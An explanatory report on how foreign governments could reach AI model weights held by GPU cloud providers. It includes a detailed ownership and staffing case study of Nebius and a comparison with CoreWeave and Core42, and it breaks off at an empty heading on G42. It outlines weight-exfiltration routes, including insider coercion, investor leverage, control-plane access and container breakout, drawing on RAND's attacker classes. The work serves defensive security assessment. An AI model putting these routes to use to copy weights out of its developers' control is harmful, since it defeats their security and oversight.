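# Foreign ownership, engineering locations and jurisdiction of GPU cloud providers

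## How could a foreign state reach a model held on a rented GPU cloud?

A GPU cloud, or neocloud, is a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, along with the data centers, networks and software around them. AI developers rent this capacity to train models and run them for users. This puts their most valuable asset, the model weights, on machines that someone else owns and repairs. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or monitoring.

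Many GPU clouds have owners in one country, engineers in another and machines in a third. Each country's government has some power over the people and equipment within its reach, and could try to use that power to obtain a model's weights. Nebius, which emerged from the Russian company Yandex, is a prominent example of this general problem. How much that power would help a government obtain the weights depends first on what the customer rents.

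### What the customer rents, and where the weights sit

GPU clouds sell three broad kinds of service. A customer who rents bare machines gets whole physical servers and installs its own software. With a managed cluster, the provider also runs the software that coordinates the servers and distributes work among them, typically Slurm or Kubernetes. With hosted inference, the customer uploads a trained model, and the provider runs it and returns the answers.

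The weights pass through much the same places in all three. They are stored as files on local disks or in object storage, a cheap and very large kind of store that doesn't use ordinary folders. Guo and Tomlinson (2026) note in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, that hardware in the largest clusters fails daily and sometimes hourly, so training jobs must frequently save their progress in files called checkpoints. Each checkpoint contains a usable copy of the weights at that moment. To run the model, a server normally reads the weights from storage into host memory, the ordinary memory attached to its main processor, and then into the GPU's high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the chip. A large model's weights are split across many GPUs.

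Disk encryption protects only the stored copy of a model. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) point out in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* that data in the accelerator's memory are unencrypted during computation, so they want tamper protection around the chip. The main attempt to protect data during computation is confidential computing, which uses hardware meant to keep data in memory unreadable to the machine's operator.

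The three services differ in how much privileged access the provider has, meaning administrative rights that let a person or program read, change or copy what runs on a machine:

| Service | What the customer controls | What the provider can still reach |
|---|---|---|
| Bare machines | Operating system, logins, disk encryption | The hardware itself, its firmware, the network, and the small management computer on each server that works even when the main system is off |
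| Managed cluster | Its own programs and data | All of the above, plus the control plane, which can start programs on the customer's machines |
| Hosted inference | The model it uploads and the requests it sends | All of the above, plus the weights in readable form, because the provider's software has to load them |

The control plane, the software a provider uses to create, configure, update and repair its customers' machines, deserves more attention than the disks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", the most sensitive class of system, and checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system. Renting bare-metal servers removes the easiest ways to reach a model, but an operator who can replace a server's firmware or physically access the server could still reach it.

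The size of the weights gives some protection against outsiders. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* describes frontier weights as unusually defensible because they take up terabytes, so nobody can memorize them or pass them on in conversation, and a transfer is hard to hide. Size protects much less against the provider, which runs the network the copy would cross and can carry disks out of the building.

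### One provider, several governments

A GPU cloud provider is rarely a single legal entity in a single country. In an invented example, a parent company in Singapore owns an Irish subsidiary, which signs the customer's contract and operates the machines. The machines are in Norway, in a hall owned by a Canadian landlord. A Gulf state's investment fund owns a fifth of the parent's shares. The engineers who maintain the control plane work in Poland, and a contractor in India answers support tickets overnight. Seven governments have some power over parts of this arrangement, but some have much more than others.

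A court or agency would naturally target the operating subsidiary, since it usually holds the contract, the machines and the passwords. The parent can instruct the subsidiary and replace its managers. A shareholder has no login, only votes and perhaps a seat on the board. The landlord controls doors, power and cooling and may never see a password, although physical access to the servers would be very useful to an attacker. The engineers personally hold privileged access, so a government can approach them at home without contacting the company. The support contractor has narrower access, but such contractors have caused large breaches. The 2022 break-in at Okta, a company that manages logins for other firms, came through an outside vendor and potentially exposed 366 companies.

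*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two principles of international law that a government could use to claim authority over a GPU cloud. The territorial principle lets a state regulate what happens on its soil, which covers the data center. The nationality principle lets it regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act, which covers the operator. The country whose users' data are on the machines may assert a third claim. The paper distinguishes these claims from control, since whether a government actually gets the data depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and agreements between states.

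The team collected public information on 775 data center projects outside the United States, in 123 countries, up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% by investment value, and 56% by value among projects with reported AI uses. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% by value. These figures are rough because the team used investment value as a proxy for computing power, counted planned projects as well as finished ones, and could not identify any operator for 53% of the projects. Even so, data centers that a country has built at home are often still subject to foreign jurisdiction.

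Which of a provider's ties count as foreign depends on where the developer is. American discussions of this subject usually focus on China or Russia, but for a developer in Paris or Berlin, the United States is also a foreign state, and its companies run a large share of the available machines. S&P Global's *Compute Sovereignty* gives the CLOUD Act and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act as examples of US laws that can compel a company to disclose data regardless of where the data are. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* describes heavy public investment worldwide in reducing dependence on foreign AI providers, and a commercial market that has grown up to serve that effort.

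### An order, an owner or an employee

A state with leverage over one of these layers can use it in three ways: serve a lawful order on the provider, act through an owner or director, or compromise an employee. A safeguard against one may do nothing about another, so it is a mistake to group them as "foreign influence", as people often do.

**A lawful order to the provider.** Legal compulsion means a binding government order to hand over data, give access or act in a certain way. The company's managers and lawyers know about the order and may be able to contest it, but the law may forbid them to tell the customer. If the company complies, its own staff copy the data with their ordinary tools, so an intrusion detection system may not flag anything unusual.

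*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the standard reference on weight theft, covers part of this question under "organizationally approved access", where some or all of an organization's executives knowingly cooperate. Its example is Carnivore, a wiretap tool that the FBI used around the turn of the century to monitor internet traffic with court authorization. The report adds that governments may use the law, or secret agreements, to make suppliers undermine their own products. But most of its analysis of state attackers assumes a foreign nation stealing in secret. It warns that organizations will find weights much harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a record of using state power on their own soil. That warning applies directly to a GPU cloud's home and host governments. At the extreme, a host government can bypass legal process altogether, as when Myanmar's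 army sent armed soldiers into data centers across the country on the day of the 2021 coup.

**An owner or director can press a company for access** without a legal order, so there may be nothing for a lawyer to contest. RAND calls the general method an organizational leverage attack, in which an investment or grant that looks innocent at first is later used to force the organization to give access. The target may never realize this has happened. For instance, an investor might promote a partnership that leads the company to install the partner's software, and the access then looks like an ordinary business decision. Outright ownership gives a state more power. The CIA and German intelligence secretly bought the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG and obtained classified information from dozens of countries over decades. A minority shareholder in a listed company has far less power, and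 would still need either someone inside with a password to carry out what it wants or a change to the system that has the same effect.

**A state could recruit, coerce or plant an employee** without the company's knowledge. This includes serving an order on an engineer personally and telling them to keep it from their employer, since the company then gets no chance to refuse. RAND points out that a recruiter need not admit to working for a state and can invent a cause that suits the target. For example, someone posing as a transparency campaigner might approach an engineer who thinks AI companies are too secretive.

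A state can recruit an insider who has no foreign tie. Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside US intelligence for well over a decade, acted out of disagreement with US policy in Central America, and Robert Hanssen of the FBI said he spied for money. Location matters most for coercion. A state that can arrest an engineer, or the engineer's parents, already has a threat it would otherwise have to create. RAND cites accusations that Russia forced Ukrainian intelligence officers to spy by threatening to kill their families. Planting an insider takes longer because the state trains a candidate before the person applies, but employers in a field screen for similar things, so one trained candidate can suit several companies.

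All three routes should be compared with ordinary hacking, which works even against a provider with no foreign ties. RAND counted 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways for an attacker to advance toward the weights, in nine categories. Only five fall under human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion, planted candidates, organizational leverage and approved access. Most of the others are technical or physical, including unpatched software, stolen credentials, flaws in the machine-learning software, taps on cables and break-ins. Big American clouds have been victims too. In the attack known as Storm-0558, intruders obtained a cryptographic key that let them forge login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook and read the accounts of dozens of organizations. Guo and Tomlinson add a danger specific to shared machines, the "breakout", in which one customer escapes from its container or virtual machine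 and reaches the underlying host or a neighbor's memory.

The public record does not show which of these paths a state would prefer for obtaining model weights. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. Models had leaked before then (RAND counts at least one case and arguably two), but a leak is not a state operation. The historical cases above involve espionage against governments, banks and software firms, so the argument that GPU clouds face the same methods rests on analogy. I think the analogy is strong, given what the weights are worth.

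### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

RAND's scale of five security levels is the usual measure of how well a developer protects its model weights. Each level corresponds to one class of attacker, which RAND calls an operational capacity (OC) and defines by people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the class definitions unchanged.

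| Level | Attacker class | Resources for one operation | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
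| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state access built over decades | The few operations that the strongest states rank highest |

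SL4 and SL5 are the levels that concern states. They differ in how high a priority the attacking state gives the operation as much as in which state it is. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. RAND also makes a weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, whereas one could "plausibly" claim that a system at SL5 thwarts most OC5 operations.

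The insiders listed under SL3 act alone. Each class includes the capacities of those below it, so an engineer working for an intelligence service is part of an OC4 or OC5 operation, which combines the engineer's access with the service's money, tools and patience. A provider's ability to stop a disgruntled employee therefore doesn't show that it could stop such an operation.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and asked them to estimate how likely a single operation would be to succeed with each attack vector. For a standard state operation, bribery and extortion each scored 4 out of 5, meaning a 60 to 80 percent chance. Planted candidates, organizational leverage and approved access scored 3, or 40 to 60 percent. For a top-priority state operation, all five scored 5, or above 80 percent. Criminal groups and lone insiders also scored 4 on bribery and extortion, but only 1, the minimum, on planted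 candidates and organizational leverage. RAND considers just eight vectors on its list out of reach for everyone but states, and these are two of them. Who owns a cloud provider therefore matters mainly to developers worried about attacks by states.

These percentages are for a victim with SL1 security, which a serious GPU cloud should exceed. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even without a full copy. The percentages are also rounded summaries of opinion, and RAND reports that opinions on human intelligence varied widely.

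RAND also lists the measures it thinks a system would need at each level, and several apply to rented machines. From SL3, any supplier whose staff or software could access the weights must be as secure as the developer, so a developer that rents machines cannot reach a higher level than its provider. At SL4 the weights must be kept in a physically separate setup, with at least a separate room for the customer's hardware. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet these isolation requirements, although a "more boutique service" might. It also wanted a clear policy that third parties never get access to the weights. SL4 is the first level that calls for vetting investors, and for this RAND refers to US guidelines on foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), the government's term for foreign power over a company that does sensitive work. RAND judged that SL5 was not achievable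 at the time and would probably require help from the national security community.

The experts disagreed most about these upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Thiergart (2025) guessed in *Security*, a talk given that May, that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3. This informal estimate concerns AI developers and is not evidence about any particular GPU cloud.

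RAND published the framework in 2024 as guidance, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime, so a provider that advertises "SL4" is giving its own assessment of itself. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model. They identified 44 attack vectors, because ideas leak through conversations and glimpsed screens as well as through servers. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a design for running trained models at SL5, and an industry task force has drafted the SL5 Standard mentioned above. The agenda for NIST's July workshop on AI data center security lists a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" next to one on a framework from NIST's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation (NIST, 2026).

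Guo and Tomlinson's draft is part of the same federal effort and was open for comment until September 25, 2026. It covers access, management, computation and storage in the computing environment. It leaves the supply chain and the people who operate the data center to a companion project. A provider's foreign ties would mostly have their effect through those two areas.

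## What ties to Russia does Nebius still have?

Until 2024, Nebius was the Dutch parent company of Yandex, which runs Russia's most popular search engine. That year it sold the Russian business, kept a few small units outside Russia, and made one of them, a young cloud service, its main business. The sale ended the corporate tie and is well documented. But many of the people who control and run Nebius made their careers at Yandex, and customers have much less information about any ties these people still have to Russia.

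### From Yandex N.V. to Nebius Group N.V.

Yandex began as a search engine in 1997. Yandex N.V., a Dutch company, became the group's parent in 2007 and listed its shares on Nasdaq in May 2011. Investors could then buy shares in the Dutch parent, but the businesses that earned nearly all the group's money were in Russia.

In 2019 the Russian state gained an indirect say in Yandex N.V., the Dutch parent. A member of the Russian parliament had proposed a cap on foreign ownership of important internet companies. Yandex responded by creating a Public Interest Foundation, with universities and business associations on its board alongside Yandex managers, and gave it a "priority" share. The foundation could stop anyone from accumulating 10% or more of Yandex N.V. It could also nominate two directors, who had a say in matters such as transfers of Russian users' data and sales of important intellectual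 property.

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Nasdaq suspended trading in Yandex's shares that month. In June the European Union sanctioned Arkady Volozh, Yandex's founder and chief executive. It accused Yandex of promoting state media in its search results and demoting content critical of the Kremlin. The sanctions applied to Volozh personally, not to the company, and he resigned. He publicly condemned the invasion in August 2023, and the EU removed him from its sanctions list in March 2024.

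By then the company had agreed to leave Russia. Nebius' *Form 20-F* (2025), its annual report for 2024 to US regulators, reports that Yandex N.V. announced the sale to a consortium of buyers on February 5, 2024, and that shareholders approved it in March. The first part closed on May 17 and the rest on July 12. The price was about $5.4 billion, well below market value, because Russia required sellers from "unfriendly" countries to accept a discount of at least half. The businesses sold had made up more than 95% of the group's revenue, assets and employees.

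The buyers paid partly in cash and partly with a large block of Yandex N.V.'s own shares, which reduced their shareholding in the company. The company renamed itself Nebius Group N.V. in August 2024, and trading resumed on October 21. In December it raised $700 million from investors including Nvidia, the venture firm Accel and the fund manager Orbis. "We are now a Western company," Volozh said, according to *Got rid of sanctions, raised $700 million*, an article by the Ukrainian technology outlet dev.ua.

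The foundation's role seems to have ended with the split. In its annual report, Nebius describes several takeover defenses, such as supermajority votes and shares with extra votes, but does not include the foundation or its share among them.

### What Nebius tells investors about Russia

Nebius states that it has no operations, employees, revenue, customers, suppliers or business partners in Russia, and no interest in any Russian business or legal entity. It has reviewed the operations, legal affairs, personnel and technology of the whole business to make sure that no "legacy connections" remain. It still warns investors that its history could slow "know-your-customer" checks, the background checks that banks and large companies run on firms they deal with.

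The statements about offices, revenue and subsidiaries are quite trustworthy. US law punishes material falsehoods in such a filing, and outside auditors examine the accounts behind some of these statements. Nebius would find it hard to hide a Russian subsidiary from them for long.

The legacy review is weaker evidence because Nebius ran it itself and describes it in a single sentence of its annual report, without naming an outside examiner or describing a method. The phrase "no employees in Russia" also refers only to where people work, so any number of employees could still hold Russian passports or have parents in Moscow.

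In the same report, Nebius disclosed "material weaknesses" in its internal controls, meaning gaps serious enough that a significant accounting error could go unnoticed. One was that it had not set up adequate controls in time for access management, system monitoring and change management in its business software. Nebius attributed the weaknesses to the split, after which it had to build its own systems, and expected to fix them by the fourth quarter of 2025. The finding concerns software that feeds the accounts, so it isn't evidence about the machines that customers rent. But a company without adequate access controls in its own business software would have had trouble proving that no old access remained.

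### Shares and votes

Nebius has two main classes of shares. Class A shares trade on Nasdaq and carry one vote each, while Class B shares carry ten. At the end of March 2025 the LASTAR Trust, which Volozh set up for his family, held 30.8 million of the 35.7 million Class B shares and no Class A shares. With 202.4 million Class A shares outstanding, the trust's share of the votes was

(30.8 × 10) / (202.4 + 35.7 × 10) ≈ 55%

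although it owned only about 13% of the company. Volozh's position as founder therefore gives him far more than influence. Nasdaq's rules class Nebius as a "controlled company", which frees it from the usual requirement that most directors be independent, though most of them were independent at the time.

The trust can decide who joins the board, and the directors in office in April 2025 were all serving one-year terms. It cannot remove a director early or change the articles of association alone. Removing a director before the term ends takes two-thirds of the votes cast, and those votes must represent at least half of the share capital. Changing the articles takes two-thirds of the votes cast and the separate approval of the Class A shareholders.

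Because of this concentration, no hostile investor can buy enough Class A shares on the market to outvote the trust, so the gradual purchase of influence that RAND worries about would be difficult. But a state that pressured Volozh or his family would be pressuring the person who chooses the board. Volozh has strong reasons to resist, because most of his wealth appears to depend on Western customers continuing to trust Nebius. According to The Moscow Times' *Nvidia Reveals 9.3% Stake in AI Cloud Firm Nebius, Sending Shares Higher* (2026), the company's market value was about $49 billion, and *Forbes* estimates his fortune at $6.8 billion. At that market value, the trust's 13% would be worth some $6.3 billion.

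Outsiders know little about the trust. Its trustee is Highvern Cayman Limited, a Cayman Islands company, and Nebius describes the beneficiaries only as including "Mr. Volozh or members of his family". Customers cannot read the trust deed to learn who may instruct the trustee or who would take over if Volozh died.

Two other holders had more than 5% of a class of shares. Orbis held 6.6% of the company and 2.8% of the votes. Vladimir Ivanov held 4.3% of the company and 7.2% of the votes, because some of his shares are Class B. The ownership table doesn't list where he lives, which would matter to a customer concerned about state pressure. Together, the chief executive, directors, employees and others who held shares before the 2011 listing had about 65% of the votes. Smaller investors don't appear in the table, and some could be Russian, but their votes would have little effect.

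Nvidia has since become a large shareholder. It announced a $2 billion investment in March 2026, and a filing reported in July showed that it held 22.26 million shares, or 9.3%. According to Morgan Lewis (2026), the law firm that advised Nebius, Nvidia bought "prefunded warrants". The buyer of such a warrant pays nearly the whole price of a share in advance, can claim the share later, and has no vote from it until then. US ownership filings count shares that a holder can acquire within 60 days, so the 9.3% may include shares that Nvidia has yet to claim.

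These filings give each holding as a percentage of its own class of shares. If 22.26 million shares are 9.3% of Class A, there were about 239 million Class A shares by July 2026, including any that Nvidia could still claim. Assuming the number of Class B shares had not changed, Nvidia would then have just under 4% of the votes and the trust about 52%. The trust would lose its majority once there were about 259 million Class A shares, and Nebius keeps issuing more to pay for data centers. Volozh would probably still dominate a shareholder vote after that, since no other holder has nearly as much voting power.

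Nebius filed its 2025 annual report on April 30, 2026, according to its first-quarter results (Nebius, 2026). A customer doing its own checks would do better to use the holdings in that report, because the March 2025 figures are now well over a year old.

### Directors

Six of the eight directors in office in April 2025 had served Yandex N.V. or its Russian operating company before the sale:

- Arkady Volozh was chief executive of Yandex N.V. from 2000 to 2022.
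- John Boynton, the chairman, was a founding shareholder and has been a director since 2000.
- Elena Bunina was general director of Yandex LLC, the Russian operating company, until April 2022, and a professor at Moscow State University until the same year. She now teaches in Israel.
- Esther Dyson, an American investor, joined the board in 2006, resigned in March 2022 and returned in August 2024.
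- Charles Ryan joined in 2011. He had co-founded a Moscow investment bank and later ran Deutsche Bank's Russian business.
- Rogier Rijnja, a Dutch former personnel executive, joined in 2013.

The other two, Ophir Nave and Kira Radinsky, joined in 2024 from careers in Israeli law and technology. The Nebius web page *The AI cloud company* also lists Bunina as a board member and head of science and education.

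These careers show familiarity with Russia but are not evidence of loyalty to its government. Three of the six are an American investor, a Dutch personnel executive and a financier who spent part of his career in London and New York. Bunina left both of her Russian posts in the year of the invasion. The biographies omit facts that are more relevant to coercion, such as the directors' citizenships. Nebius discloses family relationships among its directors and managers, but it has no duty to tell investors about a director's parents, siblings or apartments in Russia.

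### Engineers and their families

The engineers matter more than the board because they hold the privileged access, and the public knows less about them.

These staff numbers are Nebius's year-end figures for the whole group, which then included the self-driving company Avride, the data-labeling company Toloka and the online school TripleTen.

| Location | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 442 | 493 |
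| United States | 98 | 192 |
| Israel | 290 | 190 |
| Other countries | 450 | 496 |
| Total | 1,280 | 1,371 |

The largest group, 496 employees, works in "other" countries, which the table does not name. Elsewhere in the report, Nebius says its hundreds of engineers are in Europe, the United States and Israel, so most of the 496 are presumably in Europe. Nebius also offers remote work, so employees may log in from somewhere other than their office.

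According to Wikipedia's article *Nebius Group*, over 1,000 employees of all occupations came to Nebius from Yandex. In the staff table, 784 of the 1,280 people in the units that later stayed with Nebius worked in product development at the end of 2023, when those units still belonged to Yandex N.V. So the engineers who came from Yandex probably numbered in the high hundreds, spread across the cloud business and its three sister companies. Some of them had never worked in Russia.

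Former Yandex staff very likely make up a smaller share of Nebius's workforce than they once did. The businesses that Nebius kept had revenue of $20.9 million in all of 2023. Telecompaper's *Nebius revenue jumps 571 percent to USD 981 million in Q3* (2026) reports $981 million for the third quarter of 2026 alone. A company growing this fast has to hire widely. But early employees tend to design the core systems and hold the deepest access, so the falling share of former Yandex staff is weak evidence of who has the most powerful logins.

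Nebius advertises that its racks are so easy to service that one engineer can manage thousands of servers. This saves money, but it also means that one engineer who is recruited or threatened may have physical access to many machines.

Relatives and property in Russia are the hardest tie to assess. Many people who left Russia after the invasion did so because they opposed it, so they may be less willing than most to help Russian intelligence services, but they could still be pressured by threats to relatives there. Government investigators who grant security clearances routinely ask about family abroad. Nebius does not say in its annual report whether the personnel part of its legacy review asked such questions, and customers cannot answer them from public records.

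The same exposure exists at any company with Russian-born engineers, including the largest American clouds, but an unusually large share of Nebius's early staff came from one Russian-founded employer, Yandex. A Russian intelligence service could get old staff lists, home addresses and the names of former colleagues from people who still work there. This would make it easier to choose a target, although there is no public evidence that anyone has tried.

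### Code, data and suppliers

Nebius says its cloud platform was "completely rebuilt from the ground up" and launched in October 2024, three months after the sale of Yandex's Russian businesses closed. Customers could first buy the cloud service in late 2023, so an earlier version existed while the company was still Yandex N.V. Nebius also tells investors that its team has worked together on data centers and cloud software for more than a decade, so the rebuilt platform could repeat old designs even if the old code is gone.

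Anyone in Russia who still has a copy of the old code written there could study it for flaws, but exploiting them would still take an ordinary hacking operation. The risk would be more serious if Nebius's systems still downloaded software components from a server that Yandex runs, or accepted updates signed with a Yandex key. The company's technical review should have caught either problem. A large customer could ask for proof in the form of a software bill of materials, which lists every component in a program and its origin, but an outsider cannot check.

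ClickHouse, a widely used open-source database, is one visible example of software Nebius inherited from Yandex. It started as an internal Yandex project and became a separate company in 2021. Nebius owned 28% of that company in early 2025 and offers the database to customers. ClickHouse shows why origin alone is a poor test of risk, since anyone can read its source code and many companies with no connection to Russia run it.

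The sale removed the most obvious data problem, since Nebius no longer runs the Russian consumer services that held Russian users' records. Nebius also has no Russian subsidiary that the Russian government could serve with an order under its surveillance laws. Customers can monitor the traffic leaving their rented machines for unexpected destinations, but they can't monitor the provider's management network, so they have to rely on the provider to tell them where logs, support tickets and backups go.

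Nebius says it has no suppliers in Russia. That statement covers the companies it deals with directly, and Nebius acknowledges that they depend on further suppliers it does not control. Its GPUs come from Nvidia, and it designs its own servers and racks, which specialist manufacturers build. Designing servers in-house removes some outside vendors from the supply chain, but it also means customers must trust Nebius's own hardware engineers to get the firmware right.

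Nebius got much of its first capital from the sale to Russian buyers, but the completed payment gives those buyers no continuing hold over the company. At the end of 2024, Nebius held about $2.4 billion in cash and had almost no debt, so no Russian lender could have put much pressure on it by threatening to call in a loan.

### Where the machines are

None of the data centers Nebius has named is in Russia. The older sites below come from its annual report for 2024, and the newer ones from later announcements.

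| Site | Arrangement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mäntsälä, Finland | Owned | Running; agreement signed in 2015 |
| Paris, France | Leased space | Running; agreement signed in July 2024 |
| Keflavik, Iceland | Leased space | Running; agreement signed in December 2024 |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Leased space | Opened in early 2025 |
| Vineland, New Jersey | Developer builds to Nebius's design | Under construction in early 2025; up to 300 MW |
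| Béthune, France | Conversion of a former tire factory | Announced in February 2026; 240 MW |
| Lappeenranta, Finland | New multi-building campus | Announced; 310 MW |
| Independence, Missouri | New campus of about 400 acres | Ground broken in May 2026; about a gigawatt |

Nebius plans to expand in France (Saifutdinova, 2026) and is also expanding in the United Kingdom. It has announced a campus in Lappeenranta. It has also announced one in Independence, Missouri (Nebius, 2026). The Missouri campus is new construction by a foreign company, which affects how far US investment review applies to it.

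The planned sites are far larger than anything the company inherited. In March 2025 its whole network had about 45 MW of connected capacity and 30,000 GPUs. One campus in Missouri would be more than 20 times that size when finished.

The Mäntsälä data center is the only physical asset Nebius inherited from Yandex. The agreement for it dates from April 2015, nine years before the sale, and Nebius says it is the only data center it owned that ran throughout 2025. Nebius installed its first GPUs in late 2023, so the ones there are recent. Cabling, building controls and network equipment can last much longer than chips, and a customer worried about state attackers could reasonably ask how much of the Yandex-era equipment remains and who has inspected it. Renting at another Nebius site would avoid this question, but Nebius would still operate the machines.

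Lappeenranta is about 30 kilometers from the Russian border. That proximity matters more for wartime sabotage than for copying model weights, which a spy with the right login can do from anywhere.

### Who relies on Nebius, and how much that proves

Several large organizations have done business with Nebius since the split. Microsoft agreed to buy $17.4 billion of computing capacity, or up to $19.4 billion if it takes more. Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025) dates the agreement to September 8, 2025, and lists the contracting party as Nebius, Inc., a wholly owned subsidiary of the Dutch parent. Israel's government chose Nebius to build its national supercomputer. Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to defense and intelligence agencies, have also chosen to work with Nebius. Nebius says the financial company Revolut uses its service for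 running models to detect fraud and support customers.

Nebius's business with Microsoft and the Israeli government is some evidence that it has no obvious disqualifying problem. Both customers could demand documents and site visits unavailable to the public, and both would be embarrassed if Nebius turned out to have a hidden Russian owner.

The purchases are weak evidence that Nebius could keep secret weights from a state, partly because the public doesn't know what the customers put on the machines. Reflection AI intends to publish its models' weights, so a thief would gain little by stealing the finished versions. Revolut's announced uses involve sensitive customer data, but a bank's support agents don't need a secret frontier model. Microsoft could run jobs it considers less sensitive at Nebius and keep others in its own buildings. A developer that put unreleased weights on Nebius's machines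 would be risking more than any of these customers is known to be risking there.

Large customers can also get terms that others cannot. A buyer spending $17 billion can insist on separate halls, its own software and its own guards. A startup that rents a few hundred GPUs through the standard platform gets the ordinary control plane and support staff, and it can't infer anything about those from Microsoft's decision to sign a contract.

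Nvidia's stake is even weaker evidence that Nebius is well defended against spies. Nvidia supplies all of Nebius's GPUs and profits when Nebius builds more data centers, so it has a commercial reason to invest regardless of what it thinks of those defenses. Most buyers' decisions are also weak evidence, because they needed chips during a shortage and weighed price and delivery dates along with security. None of them has to publish its security findings or say which attackers it considered.

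Past official action involving the company does not prove that its cloud service is insecure. Nasdaq halted trading in its shares after Russia invaded Ukraine, and the EU sanctioned Volozh over what Yandex showed in its search results. Neither was a judgment on the security of the cloud business, which barely existed in 2022. Governments usually keep investment reviews and intelligence warnings confidential, so customers cannot safely treat a security agency's public silence as approval.

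## Where are the other GPU clouds owned, staffed and housed?

Nebius has an unusual history, but its rivals also have owners, staff and machines in several countries. The table compares it with CoreWeave, an American company, and Core42, the cloud business of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42.

| | CoreWeave | Nebius | Core42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporated in | United States (Delaware) | Netherlands | United Arab Emirates |
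| Who controls it | Its co-founders, through shares with extra votes | The founder's family trust, through shares with extra votes | G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser |
| Where staff work | 1,967 in the United States, 222 in 19 other countries | Netherlands, United States, Israel and other countries | Head office in Abu Dhabi, European base in Dublin |
| Data centers | United States, Canada, United Kingdom, Norway, Spain, Sweden | Finland, France, Iceland, United States | UAE, United States, France, Italy |
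| Known customers that build AI models | OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta | Microsoft, Reflection AI | OpenAI and Microsoft, through data centers that G42 builds |

The CoreWeave entries come mostly from CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* and describe the company at the end of that year. Most other well-known GPU clouds resemble one of the three in the table. Crusoe and Lambda are American, Fluidstack and Nscale started in Britain, and IREN started in Australia. Humain is a state-backed Saudi company.

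### CoreWeave: American owners, sites abroad

CoreWeave has its headquarters in New Jersey and listed on Nasdaq in March 2025. Shortly before the listing, its three co-founders held 83% of the votes, according to Fortune (2025). At the end of January 2026 the company had 419.0 million Class A shares, with one vote each, and 106.7 million Class B shares, with ten. The Class B shares therefore carried

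(106.7 × 10) / (419.0 + 106.7 × 10) ≈ 72%

of the votes. The founders' own share may differ a little, since other people can hold Class B shares and the founders can hold Class A. For now, a foreign investor could no more outvote them than it could outvote the trust that controls Nebius. But CoreWeave's Class B shares turn into ordinary shares by May 31, 2032 at the latest, or sooner if the chief executive, Michael Intrator, stops working there full-time. After that, an investor could buy influence on the open market.

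About 10% of CoreWeave's employees work outside the United States, in 19 countries. CoreWeave has data centers in at most five of those, so it has staff in at least 14 countries where it runs no machines. Many of the employees abroad may be salespeople, or may have joined with the four software companies that CoreWeave bought in 2025. The headcount doesn't show how many can log in to customers' machines, so a developer that rents CoreWeave servers in Spain can't tell which governments matter besides those of Spain and the United States.

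CoreWeave has more publicly known frontier customers than Nebius or Core42. OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to pay it up to $11.9 billion through October 2030, and later expanded the deal. Meta signed a contract worth up to about $14.2 billion, according to a copy of a CoreWeave earnings release on the financial-data site Equibles. *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders* claims nine of the ten leading model providers as customers. As with Nebius, the contracts don't show which customers keep unreleased weights with CoreWeave.

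CoreWeave also reported material weaknesses in its internal controls over financial reporting, a year after Nebius did. That makes it harder to blame Nebius's accounting problems on its Russian past. Both companies grew extremely fast, which is a simpler explanation.

### A parent company in an allied country

Nebius has a parent company in an allied country, the Netherlands, and large sites in the United States. An American customer can sign with a US subsidiary and use machines in Missouri or New Jersey, so US courts have jurisdiction over both the contract and the hardware. The Dutch parent still appoints the subsidiary's managers, and engineers outside the United States may maintain the control plane. A British or Australian provider that builds in Texas would have a similar structure, but without Nebius's Russian history.

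*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) points out that selling chips to a company operating in the United States is not an export, even if the buyer has a foreign parent. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, therefore cannot use an export license to attach security conditions to the sale.

Core42 had about 60 MW of capacity in the United States by June 2026, according to The National (2026). Washington obtained many of its assurances from G42 by controlling which chips could go to Abu Dhabi. It has no such control over the chips in Core42's American data centers, so the same assurances may not apply to customers there.

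### G42 and the Emirati state

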